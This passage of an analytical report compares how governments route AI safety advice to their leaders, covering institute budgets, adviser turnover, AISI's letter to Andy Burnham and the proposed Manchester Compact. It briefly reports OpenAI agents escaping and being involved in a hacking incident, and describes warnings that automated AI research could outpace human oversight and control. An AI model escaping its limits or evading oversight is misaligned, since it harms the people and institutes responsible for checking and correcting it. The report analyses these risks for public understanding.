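| Place in government | Same Office as the prime minister's staff | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
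| Main AI adviser at the end of November 2026 | Vacant | Jay Clayton as czar, with Michael Kratsios at OSTP |

The American institute has had less stable leadership than Britain's AISI. Three people headed it between April and July 2026, while AISI kept the same interim director throughout. Ian Hogarth has chaired AISI under three prime ministers, and CAISSI has no equivalent. In the White House, Sacks, Krishnan, Wiles and Cairncross all left or gave up their posts in the same year. Britain lost Leung and Geoffrey Irving, whose technical expertise was harder to replace, but most of its managers stayed or came back.

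The United States faced the harder political test, however. Labour stayed in power in Britain, whereas Trump defeated the party that had created the American institute, cancelled the executive order behind it and removed "safety" from its name. Testing continued anyway, and the people at the top proved easy to replace or do without, at least for routine work.

CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart, AISI. Its $10 million would pay for about fifty people at AISI's top technical salary, with nothing left for computing power, while AISI employs around 200. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

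A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need about $100 million, slightly more than AISI's regular budget. He proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, which suggests the institute has better support in Congress than its budget implies. AISI had far more money but still had no legal foundation at the time.

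Access to the leader is harder to compare, because no American has held a double post like Leung's. Kratsios and Cairncross came closest when they began to help manage the institute, but they were White House officials brought in by the commerce secretary, while Leung was already a technical leader when the prime minister brought her into his circle. They could get a finding to Trump as quickly as she could reach Starmer, but they would have had to rely on the testers to judge whether it was credible.

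The three CAISI officials could change this if they move to the White House and keep working with the testers. Like Leung, they could explain results in person, and there would be three of them. But the administration has not disclosed their names, and their influence would depend on whether Kratsios, Davies and Clayton let them speak to the president or only sent them questions.

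## How do other governments connect experts to their leaders?

Outside Britain and the United States, leaders have fewer specialists to call on and much less testing of their own. Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, according to *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing from ISED, the country's industry department. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's regular budget. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, so leaders elsewhere needed someone who could interpret tests that foreigners had run.

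The table groups the main arrangements by type.

| Arrangement | Example | How a warning reaches the leader | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent outside scientist | Canada | Through an advisory council, or in public | The leader can close the council, but the scientist keeps their main job |
| Adviser in the leader's office | South Korea, France | In person, or through a chief of staff | The adviser normally leaves |
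| Standing scientific adviser | India | Directly to the prime minister and cabinet | The post normally continues |
| Institute under a ministry or agency | Japan, Singapore, Australia | Through officials and a minister | Staff normally stay, but ministers change |
| Experts required by law | European Union | Through the regulator | The body stays unless legislators change the law |
| Academics close to the state | China | Mostly unknown | Untested |

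### An outside scientist in Canada

Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, has three advisory roles in Canada but no government job. He chairs the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises the industry minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on risks, and he belongs to the government's older Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. Since 2 October 2026 he has also sat on Prime Minister Mark Carney's 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Global News reports in *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* that the government is putting $150 million into his work on safer AI.

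The Advisory Group's members are volunteers who meet every six to eight weeks. Its terms of reference, in ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, let the industry department direct its work and require the department's approval before any report is published. A warning from the group therefore goes to a minister, whose officials can keep the written version private. But Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and in September he was due to address the UN Security Council. Because he is so well known, he can take a warning elsewhere if a minister is uninterested, in a way that a civil servant can't.

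The new council gives Bengio a shorter route to Carney. It is supported by a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Carney's office told Karadeglija (2026), in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, that he will "play an active role" in setting the council's agenda. That agenda includes safety, but also faster adoption of AI, support for Canadian companies and new infrastructure. Bengio will have to compete for time with other members, who include investors, entrepreneurs and a former national security adviser, Jody Thomas.

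They may also disagree with him. An earlier group, the AI Strategy Task Force, split over regulation before it finished its work in 2026. Industry groups wanted light regulation, while academics wanted legislation immediately (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI task force is split*). When a council is divided, the prime minister has to choose between experts, which is hard for a non-specialist. But he at least learns that they disagree, which a single adviser might not tell him.

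Canada's institute could not easily settle such an argument with its own tests. It is part of the industry department and does much of its work by funding outside researchers or through the National Research Council, a government research body. The 13 projects it had started with the Council included work on detecting deepfakes and on the risks of autonomous AI agents. On 3 December 2026, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the institute another $2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). If a new American model were dangerous, the evidence would probably come from abroad, and someone like Bengio would have to explain it to the government.

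Canada has changed leaders once since it set up these bodies. *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported the Advisory Group's membership on 10 March 2025, four days before Carney replaced Justin Trudeau. Carney kept the group and the institute, appointed Canada's first AI minister and later added his own council. According to ISED, the council will build on the older bodies rather than replace them.

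The change of leader therefore left Canada with more advisers than before. By October 2026 it had the new council, an older one on AI in general, Bengio's safety group, and separate councils on labour and culture. Responsibilities have become harder to follow. The safety group's terms of reference still name the minister of innovation, science and industry, while Solomon answers questions about the institute the group advises. The change of leader was also a mild test, because Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party. A less noticeable test is coming in early 2027, when the safety group's first two-year terms run out and ministers could change who advises them without dismissing anyone.

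### Advisers in the president's office

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea created the post of AI secretary in June 2025 and gave it to Ha Jung-woo, who had run an AI research centre at the internet company Naver. Lee wanted a private-sector expert to have both authority and responsibility, according to Digital Today. ZUM News reported that the post came under the presidential policy office, so although Ha worked in the president's own building, there was a superior between Ha and Lee on paper. South Korea's AI safety institute is further from the president, in a state electronics research institute under the science ministry. Its findings would normally go through the ministry before they reached the AI secretary.

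Ha served for ten months. Yi (2026), in *Korea's top AI official set for parliament run*, reported his resignation on 28 April 2026, and the next day the governing Democratic Party recruited him as a candidate for parliament. The vice-chair of the president's AI strategy council had also resigned to run, and both posts stayed empty for about four months, according to MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026). Lee announced changes to several of his senior staff in the meantime, but SBS Star noted that they did not include an AI secretary. The secretary's post was therefore empty during the July hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents.

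Lee still had an expert in his cabinet. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, had run LG's AI research institute and accompanied Lee on several foreign visits. An industry official told Digital Today that Bae's role would be extremely important during the gap but that he could not fully replace the secretary. The secretary designs strategy across the whole government, while Bae also had a ministry to run.

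On 30 August President Lee filled both posts. The new secretary was Lee Hae-min, a former Google engineer and a member of parliament from another party who had sponsored South Korea's main AI law (Financial News, *Lee Jae Myung to Replace Ministers in Economy and Security Sectors*, 2026). Ha, who had lost his election (Hwang, *The Blue House Also Undergoes a Shake-up*, 2026), returned as vice-chair of the strategy council. South Korea got Ha's experience back partly by luck, because he would probably not have been available if he had won his seat.

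The episode also shows what South Koreans expected from the post. The industry figures whom Digital Today quoted worried about unfinished projects, such as a Korean AI model and a national computing centre. None mentioned warnings about dangerous systems. An adviser appointed mainly to build an industry can still warn about such systems, but has less reason to look for them.

Emmanuel Macron's adviser in France has a similarly broad job. Clara Chappaz took over AI, digital policy and attracting foreign investment on 1 August 2026, according to Alliancy's *Clara Chappaz rejoint l'Élysée comme conseillère d'Emmanuel Macron*. She inherited part of the work of two departing advisers, and her expected tasks included preparing an investment summit and following up on France's plans for AI infrastructure. She had been minister for AI and then ambassador for digital affairs, so she knows the government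 and the industry well, but she is not a specialist in testing models.

France's president also has a special envoy for AI. Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI, held the post when she gave Hindustan Times an interview before India's AI summit in February 2026. In the interview, *Benefits should be equal, not for a few*, she discussed jobs, health care and energy use at length. INESIA, the French safety institute, handles testing. The general secretariat that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister helps to steer it, so a warning from INESIA arrives in the prime minister's part of government. Chappaz would have to hear about it and take it to the president.

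Macron can also ask outsiders for advice on a particular subject. A commission of experts delivered its report on generative AI and "vulnerabilities" on 10 November 2026, as the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) announced. A day earlier, his office had published an appeal for the security of AI. Macron cannot stand again in the 2027 election, and his successor can choose new advisers, so Chappaz may have less than a year in the job.

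### A standing scientific adviser in India

India has had a principal scientific adviser since 1999. The adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet on every science, much like Britain's chief scientific adviser. Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist, took the post in 2022. He helped launch India's AI governance guidelines in November 2025, although the electronics ministry published them. That ministry is also responsible for India's AI safety institute, which it designed as a network of universities and research bodies. A warning could go from one of these universities to the ministry and then to Sood, who can take it to Prime Minister Narendra Modi without a minister's agreement.

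The post has survived much larger political changes than any AI adviser has faced. Rajagopala Chidambaram, a nuclear physicist, held it from 2001 to 2018 under three prime ministers, as power passed from one party to its main rival and back. An adviser on AI might not be as secure, because Chidambaram came from India's nuclear programme, which both parties supported. A scientist who urged the government to delay a popular product from a major investor would test the post's independence more severely. Sood also depends on others to notice a problem with AI and explain it to him.

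### Institutes under ministries and agencies

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute says its goals are to test new AI models, help regulators and other agencies respond to risks, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. Its general manager is Kate Conroy, according to ASPI, an Australian defence and security think tank. She has a doctorate in philosophy and specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, which is good preparation for judging whether a test supports the claims based on it. She will also continue to lead the air force's work on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*.

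Conroy is well qualified, but her access to the prime minister is weak. Her post is in the lowest of the three main grades of Australia's senior executive service. A warning from her would normally pass through more senior officials, the head of the department and a minister before it reached the prime minister. Each might have good reason to check or shorten it. The advantage is that a change of government need not affect Conroy, since she is an official and not a political appointee. A new minister could still give the institute different priorities or less money.

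Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry, in February 2024. Akiko Murakami, its first director, came from an insurance company and had earlier worked at IBM. She stayed when Shigeru Ishiba replaced Fumio Kishida as prime minister that October. A 2025 law created an AI headquarters that includes every minister and is chaired by the prime minister. A future prime minister would have to change the law to close it, whereas Burnham's cabinet committee on AI could be closed without one. Ministers can discuss the institute's findings at the headquarters, but there is no guarantee that anyone will put them on the agenda.

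Singapore placed its safety institute further from the centre of government, giving the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024. The research centre works with the government's media and technology regulator, which answers to the digital ministry. University researchers are well protected from a change of minister, and in a small government they may need only a few telephone calls to reach its leaders. But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so nobody has seen what a hostile new government would do.

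### Experts required by European law

The European Union's AI Act requires a scientific panel of independent experts, under Article 68 and a later implementing regulation, according to the call for members by the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive. The Commission appointed 60 people for two-year terms on 1 June 2026. They advise the member states' authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The University of Cambridge reported that members include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, who study AI risk and the evaluation of AI systems.

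The Act also lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if its members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert names the developer and sets out the facts and the members' reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers who refuse can face fines.

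In Britain or Canada, a serious warning has to reach the country's leaders because no one below them can stop a model's release. The EU has a regulator with that power, so it can act on the panel's alert even if the alert never reaches Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the panel's 60 part-time experts, who work outside the AI Office, will usually know less about an unreleased model than the people who test it.

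The AI Office's lead scientific adviser was supposed to give the Office in-house expertise. Euronews (2025) quoted an advertisement for someone to lead the Office's scientific work on general-purpose AI, particularly testing. A European Commission organisational chart shows the adviser beside the policy units, but the AI Act does not require the post, and it took a long time to fill. *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission found nobody suitable among its own staff and opened the search to outsiders in October 2024. Applications closed that December, but the post was still vacant in May 2025, when officials had just missed their deadline for a code of practice for developers.

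Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who develops mathematical methods for checking that uncertain systems behave as they should, eventually took the job. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* places his appointment around the time the EU began enforcing key parts of the Act in August 2026. The long search shows that an organisation can create a post for an expert and still struggle to fill it. The AI Office had other specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had more than 125 staff in 2025 but also lacked a head for its safety unit.

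A new Commission could not abolish the panel by itself, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to change the law. But the Commission chooses the panel's members, whose first terms end in mid-2028, more than a year before von der Leyen's.

Von der Leyen also seems to have wanted a more personal link. In May 2026 she proposed an AI envoy who would report directly to her, represent the EU abroad and promote its AI industry, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea să desemneze un „emisar pentru AI”*. Even Commission officials were unsure what the envoy would do. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, doubted the envoy could achieve much while high energy costs and a lack of investment held back European AI.

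### What outsiders know about China

The best public evidence of experts briefing China's leaders comes from the study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured to a session on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured to another in April 2025, at which Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

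This evidence is thin because state media name the lecturer and report Xi's remarks but do not publish the lecture. Outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng warned of a danger, whether Xi had already decided what to say, or who advises Xi between sessions. Two lectures in seven years cannot be the main way that he gets technical news. Ministries, party bodies and state laboratories presumably send him reports that never become public.

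In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, the China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It links existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. People connected with it include Andrew Yao, one of China's most honoured computer scientists, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Members with such careers could well have private access to senior officials. But the association has not published a budget, reporting line or staff list comparable to AISI's, and it may be mainly a way to talk to foreigners. Xi has led China since 2012, so there is no evidence of what would happen to any of these links under another leader.

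### What foreign experts can replace

Ten governments belong to an international network of safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated images, text and other content.

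Some members have made closer bilateral agreements. On 25 May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed one in Canberra. Their institutes will share information about what advanced models can do, work together on evaluation methods and exchange research findings, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement also allows for staff exchanges, but DSIT's announcement did not include numbers or dates. Canada has a similar memorandum with Australia and pledged $1 million to AISI's alignment research, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

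These links would help if a technical expert left. If Australia lost its best specialist in cyber testing, for example, AISI could send the test designs, explain how it scored the results and perhaps lend someone for a few months. Australia's remaining staff could also compare their results with British ones, a second opinion that a small institute cannot get at home. Shared methods matter most because the institute can keep using them after the person who brought them leaves.

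Access to models is harder to share. A developer gives it to a particular institute on agreed terms, and that institute may not be free to pass on its findings. The developer's government can also interfere. Membership of the network did not stop the Trump administration from blocking foreign testers in 2026.

Foreign colleagues can help even less when the vacant post is that of the leader's own adviser. South Korea belonged to the network throughout the four months when it had no AI secretary. Another institute could have sent the government a test result, but it could not have attended the president's meetings or told him which ministry was exaggerating. An expert borrowed from another country would seldom get the security clearance for that work and might not get the president's trust.

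Exchanges also take staff away from the lender. When the EU's AI Office recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, as Transformer reported, Britain lost a safety specialist to Europe. A short secondment is easier to reverse than a new job, but the home institute still has to manage without that person for a while. AISI's own top technical posts were apparently still empty at the end of November 2026, so it was in a poor position to lend its most senior researchers.

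## How much do these advisers change policy?

Advisers to a head of government give most of their advice in private, so outsiders have to judge its effect from public evidence. They can compare what the leader said beforehand, what the adviser proposed and what the government then decided, and consider what else could explain the decision. For example, an adviser might recommend a supercomputer a month before the prime minister announces one. The adviser probably changed very little if the governing party had already promised it in its manifesto, but has a much better claim to credit if the same prime minister had cancelled the project a year earlier. Even then, other people may also deserve credit.

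Leaders tend to choose advisers who share their views, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the adviser influenced the leader. But an adviser who doesn't affect whether a policy is adopted may still change its timing or design.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. By November Sunak had founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks.

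Sunak gives much of the credit to three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Star traces AISI to a meeting with them at No 10. By Sunak's account, they told him that AI was improving faster and faster, at a speed that surprised even them, and would greatly affect jobs, security and the work of the state. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, which dates the meeting to 24 May 2023, calls Sunak himself the "driving force" behind the summit. The letter concerned a job Sunak later took with Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about how much credit he gives Amodei.

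Ministers had already announced a taskforce in April, so the meeting cannot have started the government's work on advanced AI. But the taskforce was originally meant mainly to help Britain build and adopt the technology, and the focus on safety came later. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, two weeks after the meeting. The government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair eleven days after that announcement, so he did not prompt the summit from inside government. Sunak presumably knew what kind of advice Hogarth would give, because Hogarth had warned about the race to build "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay that April.

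Hogarth and his colleagues had a clearer effect on what the government built. Under them, the taskforce became a team that tested models. The UK government justified a permanent institute partly by arguing that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that some national security tests needed such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. It could have made these arguments without technical staff, but it needed those staff to open an institute that was already testing models.

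Britain would probably have responded in some way without any of these people. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue by early 2023, and the United States announced its own institute in the same week as Britain. The advisers best explain why Britain got a testing laboratory instead of another committee, though the company heads and Sunak's own interest are the better explanation for why it acted so early.

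### Clifford's 50 recommendations

In January 2025 Keir Starmer agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations in Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. This is weaker evidence of Clifford's influence than it seems, because the government had commissioned the plan and he wrote it with the help of officials, who could presumably warn him which ideas ministers would reject. Some of the recommendations also matched promises in Labour's 2024 manifesto, such as a national data library and easier planning permission for data centres.

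Clifford's advice on computing power is better evidence of influence. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money. Clifford then recommended that Britain expand its public computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. The government accepted, and in June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. This reversal was in line with his advice, but scientists and Scottish politicians had also protested against the cancellation, so Clifford cannot take all the credit.

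The government's progress on the 50 recommendations is hard to count meaningfully because several were to continue or explore something, and a minister could call that finished after a single meeting. The specific promises are easier to check. For example, Britain now has the AI Growth Zones that Clifford proposed, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Jade Leung with establishing them.

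By contrast, the government has not yet kept a promise about safety. In its response to the plan, it promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to a policy brief by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on superintelligence. An act of Parliament would set out the institute's existence and duties, so that a minister alone could not end them. Nearly two years later, there was still no such act. An adviser can get a recommendation accepted in a day, but ministers have to find money or parliamentary time to carry it out, and by then the adviser may have left, as Clifford did after six months.

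### The missing AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, Starmer's first King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but did not include a bill. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026) that the case for such regulation had become much stronger since then. The original proposal relied on what future systems might do, but Anthropic's Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

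By the start of December 2026, the government had still not introduced the bill. It plans to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It hopes to reach that agreement through its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, whose leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. If ministers wait for the summit, the bill will arrive more than three years after Labour promised it and less than two years before the next general election is due.

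The government's expertise had grown throughout this period, and from August 2025 Leung, one of AISI's leaders, also advised the prime minister. She told the New York Times that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night, The Star reported. So the government had people who could explain why a law might be necessary.

But this does not prove that ministers rejected their advice. The government has not published what Leung or AISI's directors recommended about the bill. They may have argued for it and lost, or they may have thought that a law would make companies less willing to share their models. The institute's founding paper also gave it no role in deciding what regulation should be, so it could do its job of measuring dangers well without producing a law.

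There are other plausible reasons for the delay. Ministers wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and did not want a dispute with President Trump, who opposed restrictions on AI companies. In 2025 ministers were also fighting musicians and authors over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, which would have made it hard to keep any AI bill short.

The government is willing to legislate on other parts of the problem. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres and require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Organisations that cut corners would face tougher fines, according to 10 Downing Street. The bill mainly covers organisations that might be attacked with AI, while the developers of the most powerful models would remain under voluntary agreements. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament,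 the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan what rules required companies to report incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents, and whether those rules were adequate.

### What AISI told Burnham

The clearest public example of expert advice reaching a British prime minister is the four-page letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. It was mainly about using AI to build more AI.

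The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains the process. AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. If these agents help create a more capable model, that model can do more of the research for its successor. AISI calls using AI for this work "AI R&D automation". If the whole cycle runs without human intervention, it becomes recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

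Inc. Russia, a business magazine, published a detailed summary of the letter, though some details in the summary may come from the primer. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was overseeing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure means that people have been removed from the process, and Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

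The last stages of automation matter most. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, because people would have only a tenth of the original work left to do. Real projects would speed up less, since AI also takes time and experiments need computing power. A share of tasks is also not the same as a share of working hours. But a company could still move from a modest speed-up to a very large one without a similar jump in the share of work that AI does.

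Partial automation is also risky. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute pointed out that faster progress could leave too little time to measure new abilities and develop protections against them.

The directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. They also told Burnham that no known method could fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, which relayed a report by the German broadcaster n-tv.

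They were much less sure about the timing. According to Inc. Russia, progress might speed up considerably in 2027, but AISI did not know when this would happen or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it down, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI know the most about their research, but they have an interest in appearing to be ahead.

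At least one report left out this uncertainty. Head Topics' *Burnham's AI Dismissal Risks Digital Failure Amid Growing Security Warnings* claimed that AISI had warned that AI systems "have advanced beyond human control". The directors had concluded that AI's abilities *could* advance faster than people's ability to control them, and Burnham included that qualification when he read out their conclusion.

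### From the letter to the Manchester Compact

Burnham used the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that the world was at a "tipping point" and proposed a G20 agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would have four parts, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
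- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also gave AISI the job of publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offering its expertise to other countries. He announced the cabinet committee on AI as well.

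The first three guardrails closely match the advice. According to Inc. Russia, AISI planned draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, making automated research more transparent and managing risk. The match suggests that AISI shaped the content of Burnham's policy as well as his opinion of the danger. But others had proposed similar measures. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had written to Burnham in September calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that Amodei proposed independent evaluators, testing and risk assessments in an essay that November.

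The dates also show that the letter cannot have started all this. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date. His office said he had also been talking to AISI "over recent days". His officials could hardly have devised a G20 plan and a cabinet committee overnight. The letter was more likely a written version of advice he had already heard, in a form he could show to MPs. If so, the earlier conversations probably influenced him more, and the letter mainly helped him persuade others.

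### Was it the cyberattack?

UnHerd's Tom Ough credited both the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) with getting Burnham's attention. The attack is a serious rival explanation to the letter, because it happened days before the hearing and affected services that millions of people use. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, although investigators had not yet identified the attackers. He said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK noted that he gave no breakdown of these reports.

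Burnham's earlier statements suggest a gradual change. According to a weak source, Head Topics' rewrite of a critical comment piece, he admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in Cabinet. On 9 September, after an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Burnham told the Commons that AI posed national security risks but "could be the source of solutions". By late October his government's Budget had promised another £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He made that decision a month before the DWP attack, so he cannot have been indifferent to the subject until then.

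The attack also does not explain why he talked about AI building AI. Criminals can use an existing model to break into a government department whether or not AI helps to design the next model. The table lists the decisions separately because each probably had a different mix of causes.

| Decision | AISI's advice | The DWP attack | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 million in the Budget | Possible influence | None, because the money came first | Earlier security incidents |
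| Call for human control of self-improving AI | Strong influence | Probably only on the timing | Talks with company heads |
| Manchester Compact | Strong influence on the content | Added urgency | Britain's G20 presidency; earlier calls for a treaty |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Probably some influence | Probably some influence | Divided responsibilities since July |
| Review of every department's cyber defences | Little influence | Main cause | Warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre |

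Burnham may also have seen political advantage in calling for guardrails. Politico's Andrew McDonald thought Downing Street needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue", and The Guardian's Robert Booth expected Burnham to present Britain as a power broker, both quoted by The Week. Burnham needed a G20 theme anyway, and AI let him use an institute that few other members could match. Calling for guardrails on the day of the hearing was also fairly safe, because the heads of the leading companies were asking for limits themselves. Amodei wanted Congress to give the US government power to halt dangerous development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, and Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

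Even so, AISI probably made a difference. Without its work, Burnham might well have responded to the attack only by improving cyber defences. AISI explained a less familiar danger to him and gave him enough confidence to repeat the explanation in public. But his most ambitious proposal still depends on other governments, and he did not adopt anything as strong as Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. By early December, the advice had changed Burnham's agenda and the organisation of government more than it had changed what AI companies must do.

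### What happens when the testers lose access

AISI's influence depends on knowing things that ministers cannot learn elsewhere, and for the newest models it needs the developer's permission to learn them. In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. AISI had been able to test the original Mythos in April.

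The problem then seemed to spread beyond one company. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. The Cabinet Office told LBC that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The White House may have made its request after that test, or the restriction may have applied only to certain models.

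Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models but did not say whether these included Mythos 5.1. Asked how secure the arrangement was, he said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His answer suggests that access is not guaranteed and that Washington could reopen the arrangement.

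If AISI lost access, it could still study public models and read the companies' own reports. But a warning based on a developer's description is much weaker than one based on a test, especially if the developer disputes the warning. It would also come later, when the government might no longer have time to ask for a delay or strengthen its defences.

Access before release doesn't solve the whole problem either. According to Inc. Russia's summary, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. AISI's warning about AI building AI, its most important subject, concerns this internal use, so Britain's best-funded experts had to rely heavily on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share.

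A British law could make companies share more. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This might work with a developer that wanted British customers, but the developer could instead keep its best model out of Britain. Parliament also cannot overrule an American government that tells a company to withhold a model. Burnham would need an agreement with Washington to get access in that case, and WSOC-TV reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

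## Whom do these advisers answer to, and do ties to AI companies bias them?

British advisers formally answer to ministers, and American ones to the president or the head of an agency. But AISI needs AI companies' permission to test their newest models, and several people who have led or advised it have owned shares in those companies, worked for them or joined them later. Critics worry that advisers also serve the industry they are supposed to check, a problem known as capture. The term covers several different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

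| Possible source of bias | What would show it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Money: shares, or the hope of a job | Advice that helped a company in which the adviser had a stake, and that a disinterested expert would not have given | Shareholdings, waivers and later jobs, but no proven case of altered advice |
| Dependence: the institute needs companies to cooperate | A finding that testers softened, delayed or dropped to keep their access | Companies can withhold models, but there is no known case of a changed finding |
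| Outlook: advisers have similar careers and colleagues | A danger that they missed and people from other backgrounds saw | Overlapping careers and a long argument about priorities |

Advisers give most of their advice in private, so the lack of a proven case of bias is only weak evidence that they are impartial. But owning shares in an AI company or taking a new job at one doesn't prove that an adviser is biased either.

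### Shares

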